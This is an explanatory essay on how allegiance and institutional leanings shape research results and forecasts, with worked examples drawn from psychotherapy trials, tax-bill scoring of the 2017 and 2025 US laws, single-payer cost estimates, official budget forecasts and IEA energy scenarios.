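*Allegiance Effects in Assessment* (Lilienfeld and Jones, 2008) discusses evidence that allegiance may also affect studies of actuarial risk assessment, which uses a formula to predict, for example, whether an offender will commit another crime. Better delivery by an enthusiastic therapist can't explain an effect there, because no therapist is involved. The tool's developers may still apply it more carefully than others do, and Lilienfeld and Jones regard the mechanism as unresolved.

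*Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared education studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of research on school programs. Evaluations that developers carried out or commissioned found substantially larger average effects than independent evaluations. The paper presents evidence that this difference did not arise simply because developers evaluated their more effective programs. It remains unclear whether developers bias the results or improve how the programs are delivered.

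In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, Rebecca Wolf said there were some cases of fraud, but that fraud was not the general explanation. "Developers are proud of their products," she said. "They believe in them." Developers also have money at stake, because some federal funding requires schools to choose programs that rigorous tests have shown to work. Their belief and their financial interest favor the same result, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

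Independent evaluators can be biased too. In *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, Sherman and Strang (2009) reply to Eisner that an evaluator may want to discredit a popular program or expect a negative finding to attract more attention. They point to a 1974 experiment with police patrols in Kansas City, in which independent evaluators reported no effect on crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect even a substantial fall in robberies. Its conclusion misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial with 110 crime hot spots found that patrols did reduce crime.

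Sherman and Strang also offer their own work as a counterexample. They had designed or directed 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders may meet their victims. The eight trials that independent evaluators analyzed showed more benefit than the four that Sherman and Strang analyzed themselves.

This is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Seven of the eight trials were British, with Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University as the independent evaluator. When Sherman saw a draft of her final report, he objected that it counted how many offenders were reconvicted but not how often. Shapland added that analysis at his suggestion, and it showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials. He may have been right that this was the better measure, but a developer had helped choose the analysis behind the favorable independent result. Almost none of this had appeared in print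 before Sherman and Strang described it, so a reviewer coding the published reports would have missed it.

### When belief follows the evidence

Leykin and DeRubeis distinguish an allegiance association from an allegiance bias. Suppose a researcher runs a small trial in which therapy A beats therapy B, becomes convinced that A is better, and then runs a larger trial. If A is better, the larger trial will probably favor it too. The researcher's allegiance and results will then agree even though the allegiance didn't affect the results, and a reader who discounts the larger trial will judge the therapies less accurately.

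One way to test this explanation is to compare treatments that work about equally well, since differences in efficacy then can't produce the association. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) did this with trauma-focused therapies in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, which is evidence of bias. This inference depends on the therapies being about equally effective.

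Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) took another approach in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* They looked for pairs of trials that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposite preferences. If one therapy is better, both trials should tend to favor it, but if allegiance biases the results, each trial should lean toward its own researchers' favorite.

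*Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), the dissertation behind the paper, reports 19 such pairs. Zimmerman rated allegiance by searching the web rather than relying on the trial reports. The main results suggested bias in 10 pairs, including five of the seven most closely matched, while a minority looked more like a true difference between the therapies. This is the most direct evidence that the association is partly a bias, but it is limited because trials can also disagree by chance. The main results also used the trial authors' own conclusions about which therapy was better, so some of the bias may lie in how they described their findings.

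Researchers with opposing allegiances can also run a trial together (an adversarial collaboration). Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, compared three treatments for binge eating disorder at sites whose investigators preferred different ones. If allegiance had affected the outcomes, the treatments' relative results should have differed between sites, but the team found no sign of this.

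This is better evidence that careful design can prevent allegiance bias than that the bias is absent elsewhere. All the sites belonged to one well-controlled trial, and investigators with different allegiances worked on it together, so nobody could easily weaken a rival treatment. A 2018 trial that Maddox and Berle recommend as a model went further by having proponents of each of two therapies supervise the therapists who delivered it. If one therapy does worse under these conditions, its supporters can't easily blame poor delivery. But such a trial can't correct for beliefs that both groups share. If everyone involved expects therapy to help, they may all overstate how much patients improve, and comparing the two therapies would not reveal it.

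## Why institutions put different costs on the same tax bill or policy

When Congress considers a tax bill, government offices and research groups publish estimates of its budget cost, called scores. Their scores of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), the tax law President Trump signed in July 2025, differed even on whether the law's effects on the economy would raise or lower its cost.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) are nonpartisan and work for Congress. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) works for the president. The Tax Foundation generally favors lower taxes on work and investment. The Tax Policy Center is a joint project of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, both usually considered left of center. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and the Budget Lab at Yale are university groups.

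### From a tax cut to a budget cost

Every estimate of a bill's cost starts from a baseline, a projection of the budget without the bill. Much of the 2017 tax law was due to expire after 2025, so extending it costs money against a current-law baseline. Senate Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which treats the extension as free, as the Tax Policy Center's *One Big Beautiful Bill* explains. In the Tax Foundation's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, Watson, Li and colleagues use the same economics to estimate a ten-year revenue loss of $5.2 trillion against current law and about $1 trillion against a baseline that assumes the expiring provisions continue.

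A conventional score adds up the direct changes in revenue and spending. It allows for some changes in behavior, such as people moving income from one year to another, but holds the size of the economy fixed. Dynamic scoring includes the bill's effects on the size of the economy. CBO (2026) describes how its staff did this for the 2025 law:

1. **Work.** A lower tax rate on extra earnings makes another hour of work more rewarding, but a higher after-tax income also lets people work less. CBO estimates both responses and phases them in over three years.
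2. **Investment.** Tax breaks lower the "user cost of capital", the pre-tax return that an investment must earn to be worthwhile.
3. **Output.** In the long run, 1% more hours worked raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.4%. In the short run, households also spend part of their tax cut.
4. **Borrowing.** If debt rises by 1% of GDP, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds eventually rises by almost 0.02 percentage points, which lowers private investment by almost 0.1%. Economists call this crowding out.
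5. **Feedback.** A larger economy pays more tax, while higher interest rates make the government's debt more expensive. CBO repeats the calculation until further rounds change little.

Suppose GDP totals $370 trillion over ten years and the government collects 18% of it. If a law raises output by 0.5% throughout, it adds 370 × 0.005 × 0.18, or about $0.33 trillion, in revenue. If it raises output by 1.5%, it adds about $1 trillion. For a law with a direct cost of $4 trillion, the added revenue would offset about 8% of the cost in the first case and 25% in the second.

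Now suppose that government debt averages $40 trillion and that the law raises the interest rate on all of it by 0.1 percentage points. The extra interest comes to $0.4 trillion over ten years, more than the revenue from 0.5% higher output. Higher interest costs also outweigh the gain from growth in CBO's score of the 2025 law. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* that the larger economy improves the budget by $280 billion through 2034, but higher interest rates cost $405 billion. The law therefore costs slightly more with its economic effects ($4.2 trillion) than without them ($4.1 trillion).

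### The assumptions that matter most

The labor supply elasticity, one of the quantities in the study of economists' politics, measures how much more people work when they keep more of their pay. Revenue also depends on who does the extra work. In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025), cuts to health and food programs push low earners to work longer, while high earners work slightly less because the tax cut has made them richer. Total hours rise, but the extra work brings in less revenue than one might expect because high earners pay tax at higher rates.

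Modelers also have to decide where the government's borrowed money comes from. If it comes from domestic savers, less is left for private investment. If foreigners readily lend more, investment need not fall, but more of the country's future income goes to foreign lenders. The Tax Foundation's model is close to the second case, so its GDP estimates leave out most of the harm that debt does in the model. Watson and colleagues estimate that the 2025 law raises long-run GDP by 0.7% but Americans' income by only 0.2%, because of payments to foreigners.

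Debt cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so a model in which people plan far ahead needs an assumption about how the government eventually balances its budget. Penn Wharton assumes a future value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption. If it assumed higher income taxes instead, people in the model would have less reason to work in later decades, and the long-run result would be worse.

Even a single institution may use more than one set of assumptions. Tax Foundation analysts note that JCT averages the results of three models, which differ on crowding out, the central bank's response and what taxpayers expect.

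### Scores of the 2017 and 2025 laws

The table shows each group's estimate of the change in output and of the resulting improvement in the budget over about ten years. A minus sign in a budget column means the law's economic effects add to its cost. The budget figures leave out interest unless marked.

| | 2017 law: output | 2017 law: budget | 2025 law: output | 2025 law: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
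| JCT | +0.7% (ten-year average) | $451 billion | +0.4% (ten-year average, House tax provisions only) | $103 billion |
| CBO | +0.7% (average, 2018–2028) | about $600 billion | +0.7% (average to 2034) | $280 billion |
| Tax Foundation | +1.7% (long run) | about $1,020 billion | +0.7% (long run) | $837 billion |
| Tax Policy Center | +0.8% in 2018, near zero by 2027 | $186 billion | +0.5% (average, 2026–2034) | $267 billion |
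| Penn Wharton | +0.6% to +1.1% in 2027 | – | −0.3% in 2034 | −$420 billion |
| Yale Budget Lab | – (founded in 2024) | – | −0.2% | −$1,600 billion, with interest |
| CEA | +3% to +5% (long run, business tax proposals) | – | +4.6% to +4.9% within four years (Senate draft) | $2,100 to $2,300 billion, with interest |

The Yale budget figure is not comparable with the others. CRFB puts the highest independent estimate of the law's total cost at $4.8 trillion, so the $1.6 trillion probably includes ordinary interest on the borrowed money as well as the effect of higher rates.

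For the 2017 tax law, JCT and the Tax Foundation almost agreed on the direct cost. JCT's report, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Tax Reform Will Grow GDP by 0.7 Percent, JCT Says*, gave $1.456 trillion, and Tax Foundation analysts gave $1.47 trillion. Their final costs differed by more than $500 billion because they estimated different effects on growth. The growth figures differ partly because JCT averaged over ten years, while Tax Foundation's *Preliminary Details and Analysis of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2017) gave a long-run effect. They also differ because JCT's models allow government borrowing to crowd out investment.

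For the 2025 law, the Tax Foundation and CBO both report 0.7% more output, but the Tax Foundation's budget gain from that growth is three times as large. By the rule of thumb above, 0.7% should return about $0.47 trillion, between the two estimates. The Tax Foundation's output gain peaks at 1.2% in 2028, so its average over the decade is higher than 0.7%. The Tax Foundation also covers only the major tax provisions, while CBO covers the whole law and subtracts any extra spending. The rest of the gap must come from how much revenue each model assigns to an extra dollar of output.

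The Tax Foundation originally estimated a 1.2% increase in long-run GDP. Its staff then found an error in how the model handled housing, which had caused it to understate the harm from limits on deductions for mortgage interest and state taxes. Correcting the error lowered the estimate by half a percentage point, which is as large as many of the gaps between institutions.

The Tax Policy Center's and Penn Wharton's estimates moved in opposite directions when the bill changed. The House version made the main investment incentives temporary, and the final law made them permanent. *The 2025 Budget Reconciliation Act Will Increase Debt* (Page 2025) reports that this turned the Tax Policy Center's long-run effect from negative to positive, because the incentives now offset the crowding out. Penn Wharton's estimate for 2054 fell from −1.5% for the House bill (listed in CRFB's *How Much Would OBBBA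 Pay For Itself?*) to −4.6% for the final law. Permanent tax cuts add more debt, and Penn Wharton's newest model also allows for foreign lenders becoming less willing to buy that debt as it grows.

### Where the White House estimate comes from

The CEA's estimate of the 2025 law's effect on output, from Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), is more than six times CBO's. The method for business taxes does not explain this. White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), a chapter by the CEA, sets out a standard model in which taxes multiply the user cost of capital by:

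(1 − τz) / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the business tax rate and z is the present value of the share of an investment's cost that the firm can deduct. With τ at 25.3%, letting firms deduct equipment immediately raises z from 0.85 to 1 and lowers the user cost by about 4.8%. The CEA assumes an elasticity of −1, so investment in equipment rises by about 4.8%. CBO's published figures imply a similar elasticity, roughly −0.7. All the law's business provisions together add only 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP after four years in the CEA's main model.

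Most of the remaining difference comes from the baseline. The CEA stands apart in assuming that a deep and lasting recession would have followed if the 2017 tax cuts had expired. Consumers would have cut their spending, businesses would have closed, and GDP would have been about 4% lower four years later. The CEA counts avoiding this recession as a benefit of the law. In CBO's model, a change in demand has no direct effect on output after two years, partly because the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates to counter it.

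So far, the economy has grown more slowly than the CEA projected. CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* infers from the CEA's charts that the CEA expected growth of about 4% a year through 2028 from the law, tariffs, deregulation and other policies combined. Growth was about 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in 2026. CRFB cautions that such a miss does not show how accurate the CEA's estimate for the law alone was. McBride, of the Tax Foundation, calculates that new tariffs offset about half of the law's economic benefit, and thinks the AI boom has raised growth.

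### What happened after the 2017 law

The Trump administration credits the 2017 tax law with adding 2.5% to real GDP and $4,992 to average real wages, based on a comparison of actual outcomes with CBO's forecasts (White House 2026). The CEA also points out that real tax revenue in 2024 matched CBO's 2017 forecast, which assumed no tax cuts. This method attributes everything that CBO failed to foresee to the law. Congress also raised spending in 2018, and by 2024 the economy had been through a pandemic, several large relief programs and a surge in inflation.

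A better method is to compare firms that received larger and smaller tax cuts, since both faced the same economy. In *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History*, Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024) review this evidence and estimate that the law raised corporate investment by about 11% and long-run wages by less than $1,000 a year per worker. In 2017, the CEA had predicted at least $4,000 per household from the corporate tax cut. They also conclude that the resulting growth fell far short of replacing the lost revenue. In *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax*, Kennedy and colleagues found that the earnings gains went to executives and other workers in the top tenth of their firm's pay scale, with no detectable gain for the rest.

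These findings are more consistent with the modest forecasts than with the administration's, but they don't show which modest forecast is most accurate. Comparing firms shows how much more one group invested than another. Estimating the effect on GDP from that difference requires another model, with its own assumptions about wages, interest rates and foreign capital.

### Single-payer health care

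Under single-payer health care, one public insurer would replace most private insurance. People often confuse federal spending with national health spending when they argue publicly about its cost. Federal spending would rise greatly under any such plan because taxes would replace premiums. *The Costs of a National Single-Payer Healthcare System* (Blahous, 2018), from the free-market Mercatus Center, estimates the increase at $32.6 trillion over ten years. *From Incremental to Comprehensive Health Insurance Reform* (Blumberg, Holahan and colleagues, 2019), from the Urban Institute, puts it at $34 trillion over a slightly earlier decade.

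The estimates differ much more on national health spending, which counts what everyone pays:

| | Change in national health spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) | about −10% | one year |
| Mercatus | about −3% | ten years |
| RAND | +1.8% | one year |
| Urban Institute | about +20% | first year |

The PERI figure comes from *Economic Analysis of Medicare for All* (2018). Pollin and colleagues assumed that people would use 12% more care once it was free, and that lower administrative costs, drug prices and payments to doctors and hospitals would then save about 19% of the total. Spending would be 1.12 × 0.81, or about 0.91 of its former level. If the savings were only 8%, spending would rise to 1.12 × 0.92, or about 1.03 times its former level.

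The Mercatus result depends on paying doctors and hospitals at the rates of Medicare, the public program for older people, which are well below what private insurers pay. Blahous doubted that Congress would keep these lower rates and gave a second federal estimate of $38 trillion without them. The plans also differ in what they cover. The Urban Institute's version and the one in RAND's *National Health Spending Estimates Under Medicare for All* (Liu and Eibner, 2019) include long-term care, such as help for disabled people at home, which adds to the cost.

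*Projected costs of single-payer healthcare financing in the United States* (Cai et al., 2020) reviewed 22 cost analyses of national and state plans. In 19, projected health spending fell in the first year. The results ranged from a 7% increase in spending to a 15% saving, with a median saving of about 3.5%. Assumed savings on drugs and administration predicted the net result much better than the assumed rise in the use of care did. That relationship is partly arithmetic, since those savings are components of the net result, but it shows which assumptions the analysts disagree about. The agreement among 19 analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because no country has made this change from a system like the American one, and the analysts often had to rely on the same evidence about administrative costs.

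### Do the gaps follow politics?

Estimates of tax bills appear at first sight to follow the politics of the institutions that publish them. The administration that proposed the 2025 law published by far the most favorable estimate of it. In 2017, Treasury officials claimed that tax reform would add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, while JCT's figure was about 0.1, according to CRFB's *JCT's Latest Analysis Confirms Tax Bills Will Produce Modest Growth*. *The Economic Impact of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* (2017), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation's news site, The Daily Signal, put the long-run gain in GDP at 2.2%. The Tax Foundation's estimate was 1.7%, which was still higher than those of the Tax Policy Center and the official scorekeepers.

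Several institutions reached conclusions that went against their presumed political side. In *Big, Beautiful Bill Will Raise Both Growth and Deficits*, McBride of the Tax Foundation disputed the CEA's report, and the foundation's own estimate is that the law will add $4.1 trillion to deficits. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton model and served in George W. Bush's Treasury, told Axios that the CEA's claim was "truly fantastical" (*White House economists project falling deficits from Trump agenda*, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a center-right group whose model includes the effects of debt, found $356 billion of feedback from the House bill, compared with the Tax Foundation's $895 billion. On single-payer care, Mercatus found a small fall in national spending in its main scenario, which supporters of the policy quickly quoted, while the Urban Institute found a large increase.

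Among the outside groups, the treatment of debt explains more of the disagreement over the 2025 law than political reputation does. The White House estimate is several times larger than any of theirs, including those from groups that favor lower taxes. The difference comes from its assumption about a recession, and that assumption suits the president's case. The CEA's economists may not have chosen it for that reason, but readers have good grounds to discount the estimate.

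Many of these models also existed before the bills they scored. The Tax Foundation used a version of its model in 2017, and Penn Wharton says it kept the future consumption tax to stay consistent with its practice under the previous administration. Nobody can have designed those features to make the 2025 law look good or bad. An institution may still have built or kept a model because it liked the kind of results the model tends to produce, and its staff can revise the model between bills, as Penn Wharton did with foreign lending.

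Scoring bills from both parties with the same model would help to separate a political leaning from a technical one. A model in which debt doesn't crowd out investment makes a tax cut funded by borrowing look better, but it would do the same for an infrastructure program funded that way. Using that assumption for the tax cut but not the infrastructure program would be much harder to defend.

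## Persistent leanings in energy and budget forecasts

Nobody can fully check the score of a tax bill, because nobody sees the same economy without the bill. Forecasts of growth, deficits or solar power are easier to check, since the year in question eventually arrives. Many institutions also forecast the same quantity every year, so researchers can see whether an institution leans the same way each time. The part of its error that persists is its house effect. A simple model divides each error (the forecast minus the outcome) into three parts:

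error = house term + common shock + noise

Each institution has a house term that stays the same from year to year. The common shock is shared by all forecasters in a given year, as when a recession surprises them all, and noise is whatever remains.

Suppose a finance ministry and an independent institute forecast economic growth for four years, in percent:

| Year | Ministry | Institute | Outcome | Ministry's error | Institute's error |
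|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 | +3.4 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The ministry's forecast is the higher of the two every year, by 0.5 points on average. The outcomes cancel when one forecast's error is subtracted from the other's, so anyone could have calculated this gap before knowing how the economy did.

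Bias is harder to establish. Over all four years, the average error is +0.9 for the ministry and +0.4 for the institute, so both look too optimistic. Without the recession in year 2, the averages are +0.1 and −0.4, so the ministry looks about right and the institute too pessimistic. To estimate bias, an analyst has to assume that common shocks average out to zero, which is reasonable only over many years.

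### The White House and the Congressional Budget Office

CBO (2023) compared its own forecasts with those of successive US administrations and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The records go back to around 1980. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual real growth over two years | about 0 | +0.3 | about 0 |
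| Annual real growth over five years | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Three-month interest rate over five years | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

Administrations predicted faster growth than either of the other two forecasters. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year makes the projected economy about 1.5% larger after five years, which raises projected tax revenue.

The administrations' average two-year error of +0.3 is weak evidence of bias by itself. Their forecasts typically missed by about 1.5 points, so the average error over some 40 forecasts could easily be off by 0.2 or more by chance. The gap between the administrations and CBO is better evidence of a lean because shocks that hit both forecasters cancel out.

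Administrations forecast lower interest rates than CBO did, which makes government debt look cheaper, but their forecasts were also the closest to actual rates. Rates trended downward over the period, and every forecaster guessed too high. A difference that favors the administration is therefore not always a sign of bias.

The current gap between White House and CBO growth forecasts is unusually wide. CRFB reports that the White House budget office projects growth of 2.9% a year from 2032, compared with CBO's 1.8%. Part of the difference comes from the White House's assumption that Congress will enact the president's proposals. In 2025, the administration's forecast was also well above the median private forecast, according to Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts*.

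*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, which covers 31 countries, found that official forecasts were more likely to prove too optimistic when they were especially optimistic compared with private ones. That is a reason to doubt the 2.9% figure now, although it doesn't prove that the figure is too high.

### Official optimism in other countries

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected government forecasts from 33 countries. On average they were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked:

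| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

When growth fell one point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a percent of GDP. The three-year error in growth would therefore account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points in the budget error. Spending above the plan may explain some of the rest. Frankel adds that a budget forecast can also serve as a target, and that officials may set an ambitious one knowing they will probably miss it.

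The error in three-year budget forecasts for the United States and the United Kingdom was around 3% of GDP, about as large as their average deficits, so both governments were in effect repeatedly forecasting that their deficits would disappear.

Euro area deficit forecasts show the clearest sign of governments' interests at work. The Stability and Growth Pact limits deficits to 3% of GDP, and *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that from 1999 to 2007, euro governments persistently and wrongly avoided forecasting deficits above that limit, while private forecasters, who were not bound by it, did not. General optimism would not explain why the official forecasts stayed within the limit so consistently. Frankel and Schreger argue in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* that biased forecasts can defeat a budget rule, because a government can meet its target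 on paper and postpone the spending cuts.

One proposed remedy is to have an independent body make the forecasts. In Chile, panels of outside experts have estimated the long-run trends behind the budget since 2000, and Frankel credits them with keeping official forecasts from being too optimistic, even in booms. Chile's one-year-ahead growth forecasts were 0.8 percentage points too low.

It is hard to know how much of this the panels achieved. Chile exports commodities, and the commodity exporters in Frankel's sample tended to be less optimistic than other countries. The budget forecasts of Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were all too pessimistic on average. The comparison between CBO and the White House is cleaner, because both forecast the same economy in the same years. It supports the view that independent forecasters lean less toward optimism on growth. But the White House has kept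 publishing its own forecasts alongside CBO's, so an independent body does not necessarily change what a government announces.

### Forecasters and the president's party

Private forecasters can lean too, even though their clients pay them to be accurate. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) uses a Wall Street Journal survey that names each forecaster. The team identified the politics of 122 of more than 300 forecasters from donations, voter registration and past work for partisan groups (Lakdawala, 2025).

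When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. Under Clinton, Obama and Biden, the two groups' forecasts were almost identical. A constant bias in each forecaster cannot produce this pattern, because it would affect their forecasts equally under every president.

*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023), an early draft, shows how the team removed such constant differences. For example, if Republicans forecast 2.9% and Democrats 2.4% under a Republican president, the gap is 0.5 points. If they forecast 2.6% and 2.5% under a Democrat, the gap is 0.1 points. The difference between the two gaps, 0.4 points, is the part associated with the president's party.

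The partisan gap appeared only in forecasts of GDP, not in those of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine the data with what they already believe:

forecast = w × data signal + (1 − w) × prior belief

The weight w is higher when the data are more reliable. If two forecasters' prior beliefs differ by one point, their forecasts differ by 0.1 when w is 0.9 and by 0.4 when w is 0.6. GDP is harder to predict than the other quantities, so prior beliefs can affect GDP forecasts more.

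Republican forecasters also became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news. This suggests that the gap comes from beliefs about the effects of tax cuts, which also divide the modelers who score tax bills. The Republican forecasters' belief could be correct, though Kay and colleagues found that they were less accurate under Republican presidents, which is evidence against it. But all four US recessions between 1990 and 2023 began under Republican presidents, so any group that forecast higher growth in those periods would tend to look less accurate. Because the data cover so few presidencies, the evidence that forecasts differ by party is stronger than the evidence that Republican forecasters are biased.

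### Solar power and the difference between a scenario and a forecast

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up in 1974, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. It has a poor record of forecasting solar power. In 2000 it expected the world to have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020, and Energy Bulletin notes that installers later added about that much in a single year. The 2018 edition's main scenario had annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The 2025 edition projected about 540 GW for that year, six times as much, according to TaiyangNews's *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

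*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. Each edition projected that annual installations would stay near their latest level, although they had been growing fast. A later review of every edition from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarizes, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but most projections of solar power were far too low.

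Many other modelers made the same mistake, although it looks like a house effect. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examined scenarios from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy use and the climate together. Most of the scenarios had less solar and wind capacity in 2020 than the world did. For solar, 85% had higher future costs than the paper's median forecast. The IEA therefore shared much of its error with the field, and comparing institutions would not have revealed the shared part. This shared error is also poor evidence that the IEA's ties to particular governments lowered its solar figures.

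The IEA no longer revises its renewables forecasts only upward. It raised its five-year forecast for renewable power by 76% in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. But in October 2025 it cut its forecast for solar growth through 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

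Those five-year figures are forecasts, or judgments about what will happen. The long-range figures in the *World Energy Outlook* come from scenarios, which are calculations of what would happen under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions are likely. The IEA stresses that none of its scenarios is a forecast, as Carbon Brief's *IEA* notes. If governments adopt policies that a scenario left out, its numbers can be far off even if the model is sound.

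A fair test would rerun the old model with the policies governments later adopted. Suppose a scenario without new subsidies has 100 GW of solar, governments then introduce subsidies, and the world builds 300 GW. If the model gives 180 GW once the subsidies are included, 80 GW of the 200 GW error comes from policy and 120 GW from the model. Without such a test, modelers can excuse any error by saying "it's not a forecast". A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) made roughly this complaint, and also objected that outsiders could not see how the model worked.

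The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) faces the same difficulty, because it generally assumes in the main case of its long-term outlook that current law will continue. In 2015, for example, it assumed that a federal tax credit for solar projects would shrink after 2016, as the law then required. Congress extended the credit that December.

### Oil demand and the return of a scenario

Until 2019, the IEA published a Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies governments have already enacted. The IEA then dropped it and relied more on the Stated Policies Scenario, which adds policies governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force. By 2024, all of the IEA's scenarios had oil demand peaking before 2030.

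American supporters of fossil fuels objected. The National Center for Energy Analytics published several critiques of the agency's scenarios. In July 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the United States would leave the IEA unless the agency changed how it operated. That November, the IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario, in which oil demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expects 123 million.

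The IEA said the scenario was useful again now that the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis had passed. New Energy World's *IEA scenarios see no oil demand peak before 2050* (2025) linked the change to US hostility instead. The timing is consistent with political pressure but doesn't prove it, and the IEA had published such a scenario for years without a threat of this kind. If the pressure worked, it changed which question the agency answered, but the answer could still be sound.

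Commentators also disagree about how to describe the scenario. NCEA's *The return of realism in global oil forecasts* calls it a more realistic baseline. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, says it amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their plans. Both describe the same assumption, and the scenario is not a forecast under either description.

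The remaining gap of 10 million barrels a day between the IEA's and OPEC's forecasts for 2050 matches their interests, since OPEC's members sell oil and most of the IEA's members buy it. But the two outlooks make different assumptions about policy, so the gap is not purely a house effect. Nobody will know which forecast was closer until 2050.

The 2026 edition kept the Current Policies Scenario. Evans reports that its main scenarios changed little despite the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Oil demand has fallen this year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*. This is a common shock in the terms of the model above, and one such year is weak evidence of which institution leans.

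### Interests, rules and unequal costs

An institution's forecasts can lean in one direction because someone benefits, as in the euro area. They can also lean because the institution follows a cautious rule, or because one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

CBO's projections aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO 2026). For example, the maximum deduction for state and local taxes will shrink from about $40,000 to $10,000 after 2029 unless Congress acts, and CBO (2025) includes that drop in its forecast. This rule spares CBO from predicting how Congress, its employer, will vote, but it produces errors whenever policy changes. CBO's January 2025 projection of that year's federal revenue was $203 billion too low, according to CBO's review of its 2025 projections (2026). Customs duties accounted for $114 billion of the error, largely because the president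 raised tariffs after CBO made the projection.

A deliberately skewed forecast can be reasonable when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose a treasury knows that revenue will be $90 billion, $100 billion or $110 billion, with equal probability. If its forecast is too high, it has to make emergency cuts, which do 3 units of harm for each billion of error. If its forecast is too low, it holds back spending needlessly, which does 1 unit of harm per billion.

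| Forecast | Harm if revenue is $90 billion | Harm if $100 billion | Harm if $110 billion | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| $100 billion | 30 | 0 | 10 | 13.3 |
| $110 billion | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The treasury does best by forecasting $90 billion, even though it knows that revenue will average $100 billion. More generally, if each unit of error causes a loss of L when the forecast is too low and H when it is too high, the best forecast is the value that revenue has an L / (L + H) chance of falling below. Here L is 1 and H is 3, so the best forecast is the 25th percentile.

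Someone who tracked this treasury's forecasts for decades would find a house effect of −$10 billion, even though the treasury had made no mistake and had no wish to mislead. But an investor who needs the average would be worse off taking its figure at face value, so the treasury should also publish the probabilities.

Frankel cites studies showing that Canada's government overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Euro governments also had a budget target, but they underestimated their deficits. A likely reason for the difference is that Canada's government expected to be blamed for a bad outcome, while euro governments could put off criticism with a favorable forecast.

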